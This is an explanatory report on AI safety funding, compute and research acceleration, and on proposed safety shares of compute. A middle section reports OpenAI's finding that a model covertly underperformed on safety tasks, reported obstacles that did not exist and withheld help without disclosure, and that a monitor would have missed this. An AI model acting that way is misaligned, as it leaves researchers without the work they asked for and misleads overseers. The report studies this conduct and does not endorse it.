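Money is still the main shortage for independent groups in China, where the obstacles to funding are largely legal. It could also become scarce again in the West. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Anthropic has since done so, but the wealth of donors who hold its shares still depends on the share price.

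Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the frontier companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted passed on Claude's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. These are quick guesses, but even a 10% chance matters to an organisation deciding whether to hire people for five years. Chen suspects that donors outside the companies also have much of their wealth tied up in AI.

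Another of Chen's commenters pointed out that a crash might make safety funding less urgent, because AI progress would probably slow too. But research groups would still have to dismiss people they had spent years training. Unspent money in a safe account is therefore partly a reserve, and the grantmakers are a little harsh to call it idle. Money that donors leave in AI shares can't serve as a reserve against a crash, because it would lose value at the same time.

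### Computing power and access

How much computing power a safety researcher needs depends on the research question. A university can afford to train one of DeepMind's common autoencoders. Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases models whose weights anyone can download, offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, August 2026). If the credits bought chip time at $2.50 an hour, a full grant would pay for 20,000 chip-hours, enough for 40,000 half-hour training runs like those in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment with automated researchers. But training autoencoders on every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, estimated at roughly $14 million, would take 280 full grants.

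Researchers can also study the behaviour of frontier models without owning them. In 2025 Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models through the interface that OpenAI sells to developers. The results may not apply to ChatGPT, which adds its own instructions and filters. Outsiders using the interface also can't read activations, retrain the model or compare snapshots from different stages of training, which are the things an interpretability researcher most wants to do when a model has behaved strangely.

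Research that uses a company's internal data depends on the company granting access, which money alone can't buy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they provide access and free use of their models. Anthropic still removed much of the evidence from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details could show other developers how to go faster.

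Inside the companies, access is easier and the shortage is more likely to be of compute, as it was for OpenAI's Superalignment team. A donation to a university wouldn't have helped that team.

### Do researchers know what to do with more?

The field has plenty of research topics. Open Philanthropy (2025), now Coefficient Giving, listed 21 areas of technical safety research it wanted to fund, marking some as favourites and warning applicants that others would face a high bar. After testing OpenAI's models, Anthropic wrote that no single team could explore all the productive ideas for such evaluations.

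Having a topic is far from having a good project, however. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in or before early 2025 that the organisation was short of grantmakers, but that when its staff looked for opportunities they might be missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. This is better evidence of a shortage of ideas than any list of topics, although excellent projects also need excellent people, and a funder can't easily tell whether the ideas or the people were missing.

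Many of the projects Coefficient Giving now wants don't depend on a scientific breakthrough. Examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Capable founders with funding could produce these fairly reliably.

Interpretability is different because researchers disagree about the goal. With extra resources, Leo Gao would try to understand small models completely, Nick Cammarata would label neurons on an enormous scale, and DeepMind's team would work on specific safety problems. A larger budget could support all three, which makes sense when nobody knows which will work. The idea the field most lacks is probably a good test of whether an explanation is right.

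### How much AI research does AI already do?

If experienced people are the scarcest input, AI systems that can do their work might remove the shortage. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint, Anthropic based the estimate on internal work records, including Slack messages, and placed the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement.

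At AL4, the level the 26% figure refers to, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

The 26% is a share of work, and it doesn't show how much faster the work goes. A standard formula known as Amdahl's law connects the two. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

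overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no other help, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speed-up could be larger because AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead, or smaller because people have to check what it does. Work records may also miss thinking that nobody wrote down, which could make AI's share look too large.

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, compared how fast scores rose on Anthropic's index of model capability before and after October 2025, including scores for unreleased models. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the acceleration at about twofold, within a range of 1.3 to 3.

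METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes how uncertain that number is. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

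In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole might be only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if 55% of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes about twice as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review, which hasn't sped up as much, has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

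METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

All of this concerns capabilities, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for safety research, though safety work got a larger share of Anthropic's compute for AI-driven research than of its research compute overall. If capabilities research doubles in speed and safety research doesn't speed up, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability, so even doubling the safety staff might only make up for the lost time.

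### An agent that quietly does less

The best evidence that AI can do alignment research is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, in which agents beat 28 experienced researchers at reducing ten known failures. But OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* suggests that other agents may not work as hard on safety as on capabilities.

OpenAI's researchers noticed in August that GPT-6 Astra kept adding unnecessary steps to safety projects, dropped solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, on evaluating sabotage by models, made no progress for days, then progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

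To test this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. OpenAI used a checklist hidden from the model to measure how much it finished. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

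The researchers then removed runs step by step to see where the gap came from:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap came from runs in which the model neither refused nor wrote down a decision to hold back. A monitor that looked only for such decisions would have missed these runs. The last row suggests that ethical doubts contributed to the drop but doesn't prove it, because tasks that raise doubts may also differ from the others in other ways.

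When employees used Astra for everyday work, it explicitly decided in its reasoning to secretly withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's warning that the 0.25% may be a lower bound, since the experiment found that Astra underperformed even when its reasoning stated no such decision.

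OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. Its simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious, and telling Astra to be careful did widen the gap by half. Safety researchers often ask for things that look harmful, such as a model trained to evade monitors. OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. It objects that Astra appeared to cooperate without telling the researcher what it had left out. Neel Nanda likewise said that an aligned model would simply tell the user it didn't want to help.

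The cause isn't settled. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and in some tests one of the automatic graders used in that training rated secretly underperforming above both honest alternatives, refusing and doing the whole job. Subtracting the weight changes associated with one set of training examples made the gap disappear, but OpenAI couldn't show that either the grader or those examples had caused it.

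This problem affects one family of models, and Sol's results suggest that developers can avoid it. The problem, or at least a related one, persisted in the next release. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the successor models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work.

Using more agents may not make up for a 40% drop in completed work. If an agent secretly gives up on a method, the researcher may conclude that the method doesn't work, and a thousand copies of the same agent could give the same misleading answer. Using models from different developers offers some protection, but results that people can check without trusting the agent offer more.

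### Why research that is easy to check gains most

Automation speeds up doing research more than checking it. Suppose a project takes a person ten days to do and two to check, and an agent does it in one day. The total falls from 12 days to three, a fourfold speed-up. If checking takes ten days instead, the total falls only from 20 days to 11. If a program can check each result in minutes, a team can run thousands of attempts and keep the best, and computing power becomes the limit.

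Checkable tasks also have an advantage earlier, during training, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score results. Developers can train agents directly on problems that are scored automatically, so agents tend to become good at those first. People can also use the score to tell when an agent is doing less than it could, if they know what a good score would be.

Much of capabilities research is of this kind, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the prediction error for the same compute. Some safety research is too. Agents can search for prompts that break a model's safeguards, train probes on labelled examples, cut the rate of a known failure without harming other abilities, and reduce the compute needed to train autoencoders.

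It is much harder to check whether a model has a dangerous goal that nobody has thought of, whether an explanation of its internals is right, or whether today's alignment training will still work on a far more capable system. An agent could write a persuasive answer to any of these questions in an hour, and an experienced researcher might need weeks to find a mistake in it. More agents would then add to the work waiting for experienced researchers, who are the scarcest people in the field.

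Researchers can make the answers to some of these questions easier to check, for example by planting a goal in a model or using small networks whose mechanisms they already know. Building such tests may therefore be a better use of money than running more agents, at least until there are enough tests for the agents to work on.

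## What share for safety has been proposed, and what might it buy?

Proposals for safety's share range from 5% of a company's compute to a third of its research budget. Anthropic seems to give safety a little less than 5% of its compute now. Nobody has measured what the proposed shares would achieve. In an economic model by Li Gan, giving safety much more compute early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but Gan had to assume how well safety research works.

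### The proposals

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. Four frontier companies spend very roughly $58 billion a year on developing models, so a third would be about $19 billion. That is 22 times the $870 million a year spent on outside safety work and the companies' own safety staff. Much of the new money could go on chips, but the field is short of experienced researchers and good projects, so it would still have trouble using so much quickly.

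In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. At least another 25% would go to safety research whose results the companies publish, or to safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5% while everyone learned how to run the system, and the group recommends trying out minimums of 5–20% now.

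The third and the 25% look different partly because the third is a share of research and the 25% is a share of all compute. By Gan's figures, 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers. If all of that counts as research, a third of it is 24% of the total.

| | Customers | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split in Gan's model | 45% | 5% | 50% |
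| A third of research, on Anthropic's 2026 accounts | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 70% | 25% | 5% |

The two proposals would give safety almost the same amount of compute, but one would leave about ten times as much for capabilities research as the other. The AI Futures Project's plan is mainly a way to slow AI development, with more safety research as a second benefit.

A later proposal from the same group, by Larsen and Dean, focuses on the slowdown and would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would give a one-year delay to the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to put stronger rules in place.

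### What the extra time would be for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly and use the time to make them safe, but he doesn't propose a specific share for safety. His plan has three steps, the first of which is for companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

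Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

In April 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to need five to ten years. A year or two would be useful, but it would cover only between a tenth and two-fifths of that time.

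### Would China overtake the United States?

Amodei himself used to make this objection. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he wrote that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he couldn't see how to persuade them to stop.

One reply is that Chinese companies depend on American progress, because they train models on the output of American ones and can copy methods that American companies have shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US. It concludes that the US would lose a good part of its lead under limits on compute, but probably not all.

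The US also has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so a faster race might just give China stronger models to steal.

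These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that a slowdown of several months would be acceptable. They give much less support to a slowdown of many years without China's agreement.

### Law, politics and lost benefits

Companies that agreed with each other to slow down could break American competition law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei has suggested that the government issue waivers, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down for Safety* (2026).

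A share set by the government would probably avoid this problem, since the companies wouldn't be making a deal with each other, but it may need a new law. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that no existing US statute mentions how companies allocate compute, and that Congress works too slowly for the group's timelines. The group had acknowledged that Congress might need to approve some of its ideas.

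Ghaffary reported that in September 2026 President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on monitoring models and using independent auditors. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

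Others doubt that anyone can slow AI down. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, who thinks people are deluding themselves if they believe they can control the speed. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, expects competition to keep AI companies pushing ahead whatever they say.

A slowdown would also delay the benefits of more advanced AI, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says could include faster economic growth and cures for diseases. The institute would push companies to move resources to safety or to wider use of existing AI only once automated AI research passes a specified level of risk. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the harms. They worry that regulation could backfire or concentrate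 power in a few companies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that people can enjoy the growth from AI only if they avoid its risks. His group's plan would keep existing models available, because most compute would go to customers. The delay would still hurt patients waiting for a drug that only a stronger model could find. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, takes this harm seriously but still wants to slow down.

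### How Gan's model works

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how a company should divide its compute if a regulator wants to minimize risk while limiting the loss to customers. Gan's model covers 18 months, in which AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. The company starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

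Capability advances at the speed

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the current level of capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period. φ(F) is the productivity of research at that level, and it rises tenfold over the same period because better models are better at research. K is the company's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research, so xK is the compute this research receives. The exponent ε is an elasticity, which Gan sets to 1/2.

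Halving x therefore multiplies the speed by (1/2)^(1/2), or about 0.71, at any given date and level of capability, so a company that gives up half the compute loses only 29% of its speed. A company that halved its research share throughout would finish after 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

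Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the model multiplies the danger at every later moment by e^−S. If safety gets a share s of the compute, S grows each month by

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05))

At the starting share of 5%, the bracket equals 1. A year of safety research then adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger to 36% of what it would otherwise be. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from watching its models in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so nearly tripling safety's share to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%. In the formula that links understanding to effort, this corresponds to a *b* of about 0.25 at the starting share, rising towards 0.5 for very large shares.

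Some of the danger builds up with every month that a dangerous model is in use, and the rest comes from each step up in capability, however fast the company takes it. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each step but also prolongs exposure to dangerous models.

### From 75% to 51%

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which has a 75% probability over the 18 months at the starting split. In the main comparisons, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received in that time, or about two months' worth.

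| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Starting split | 75% |
| Customers give up compute at a constant rate | 58% |
| Customers lose the same value, but mostly early on | 51% |
| Capability research can give up compute too | 50–51% |

In the second row, safety gets 14.8% of compute throughout and customers keep 35.2%. In the third row, safety starts with more than a third of all compute, then falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early safety research is worth more because its findings reduce all the later danger. It also takes less away from customers, since the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

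If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The risk is 1 − e^−H, where H is the total hazard over the whole period. The approach cuts H by about 49% in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting risk is 75% and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25%.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

If compute is taken from capability research, customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up when it finishes. Each percentage point taken delays the finish by 0.11 months, or about three days, which also gives safety researchers more time. With the constant split in the second row of the table, moving a little compute to safety from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than moving the same amount from customers.

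Which source is cheaper depends on how much compute customers can use at the end. The model assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of customers' share, which is 35.2% before the finish. If it can jump to 95% afterwards, the value rises by

√(0.95/0.352) − 1 ≈ 64%

Delaying such a large gain would lose more than taking compute from customers, so customers should give up the compute. If customers can never use more than 45% of the compute, the gain is only 13%, and taking compute from capability research loses less. In Gan's model, the two losses are equal when the gain is 34%, which corresponds to a final customer share of 63.5%.

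The threshold depends on how the company already splits its compute. If more than 64% goes to capability research, a small cut delays that research so little that the company loses less by taking safety compute from research than from customers, however much compute customers could use. Anthropic uses 73% of its compute for everything other than paying customers. Because that is above 64%, Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But not all of the 73% is research, so the research share could be below 64%.

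The answer also depends on how much customers would lose. Each chip taken from them hurts more as their share shrinks, so the larger a safety programme is, the more of its chips should come from capability research.

### Where the assumed effect comes from

Gan derived the effect of safety research, 0.086, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project rather than from any actual safety research. The example gave a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed and around 40% if the government limited each company's assessed risk. The group said it was highly uncertain and was giving these numbers as an example. Gan treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, then chose the value that made the model reproduce it. Gan says the results show what these judgements imply and aren't estimates of the real risk.

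Gan also varies the effect while keeping the underlying danger the same. The next table compares the starting split with a constant split in which safety gets 14.5%, capability research keeps 50% and customers get the rest. The last column is calculated from the two probabilities.

| Effect of safety research | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 14.5% for safety | Cut in total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
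| A quarter of the assumed effect | 97.9% | 96.8% | 12% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% | 21% |
| As assumed | 75.0% | 58.1% | 37% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% | 49% |

The starting risk also changes, because the 5% that safety already gets becomes more or less useful. If safety research is a quarter as effective as Gan assumes, nearly tripling its share hardly changes the outcome. If it is less than about 16% as effective as assumed, taking compute from capability research reduces the danger less than taking it from customers, because slower capability research leaves people with dangerous models for longer while safety researchers learn little.

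The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top level, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger instead continues at full strength and declines only as safety knowledge grows, the same 14.5% for safety leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

Some of Gan's conclusions are more reliable than the probabilities. For a given loss to customers, the best constant split barely depends on how effective safety research is. In ten versions of the model in which safety work doesn't advance capabilities, a split chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best one. A regulator who didn't know how effective safety research is could therefore choose a reasonable split for a given loss, but would find it much harder to decide how large that loss should be.

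The advice to concentrate safety work early is less secure because it depends on safety research being equally productive throughout. Amodei thinks safety research has become far more useful as models have improved. The AI Futures Project similarly wants most of the slowdown to come late, when smarter AI can help with alignment. In Gan's model, shifting safety compute later relative to customers' compute could make sense only if the productivity of safety research more than tripled during the 18 months. That is possible if AI systems take over much of the work.

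### How much money would be worth spending?

Gan's model has no prices, so a government can't use it to work out how many dollars to spend. Charles Jones addresses that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), and ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

Jones weighs safety against people's consumption, while Gan weighs it against a company's service to its customers. Gan describes an earlier Jones model, from 2016, in which society divides its research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them. If its value falls quickly enough, they should move more of their research towards saving lives, so safety's share rises over time. In Gan's model, safety's share falls relative to customers' share, mainly because Gan values service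 to customers equally at every date, apart from a small discount, and because the danger ends after 18 months. Jones's result is a guide to how a growing economy should treat risk over many years, while Gan's applies to a short and unusually dangerous period.

Even a small reduction in risk could justify a large safety budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and that the world spends an extra $20 billion a year on safety for five years. The total of $100 billion is a thousandth of the loss, so the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In even the weakest case in the table above, the chance falls by more than one percentage point. But if the extra work had no effect, it would not be worthwhile, however large the potential damage.

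### Checking how much compute goes to safety

A company's compute is easier to check than most of its activities. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that outsiders can measure compute, for example in operations per second, and that only a few companies have enough to matter. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also describes compute as detectable and quantifiable. But Casper (2025) warns that rules based on compute need clear accounting standards, because people still disagree about what to count.

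Larsen and Dean propose that each company keep a database of every job it runs, listing the user, chip type and chip-hours. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and convert hours on different chips into a common unit. Auditors would check the result. Companies would have to build some of this from scratch. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its compute as a single total rather than by job, and its estimate that 6% of research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels.

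Lifland argues that a company could evade almost any rule for slowing AI, including rules that don't mention compute, by doing the forbidden work on compute hidden from the auditors.

It is much harder to tell what a computing job is for. Suppose a company uses an interpretability tool to find out why a model gives up on difficult tasks, then fixes the fault. The work might expose deliberate underperformance, but it would also improve the product, and the chips run the same computations either way. The company knows far more about its plans than an auditor does, and if it has to meet a minimum share for safety, it has a reason to call the work safety.

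Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. If interpretability starts to improve models reliably, an auditor who applied this rule strictly would stop counting much of it as safety work just as it became more useful.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgements by making companies publish the results and code from their safety compute. A company could still use that compute to improve its models, but it would pay for all of it and its competitors would get the results too. Auditors would mainly check that everything had been published, which is easier than judging what the compute was for.

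If companies had to publish their safety research, they might study older or simpler systems, because they wouldn't want competitors to learn from experiments that use their best models and code. This could be a serious loss for interpretability, since findings often don't carry over from one model to another. The AI Futures Project would allow approved exceptions, for instance for code that reveals a model's design. It would also start the safety share at 5%, so that little harm would be done even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Alternatively, it suggests letting companies keep the work private while auditors estimate how much it would improve their frontier models.

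None of these checks shows whether the safety research is good. A company could meet a 25% minimum with very large experiments that teach researchers little. The rule would also favour projects that need many chips over projects that mainly need people's time, such as checking by hand whether an explanation of a model is right.
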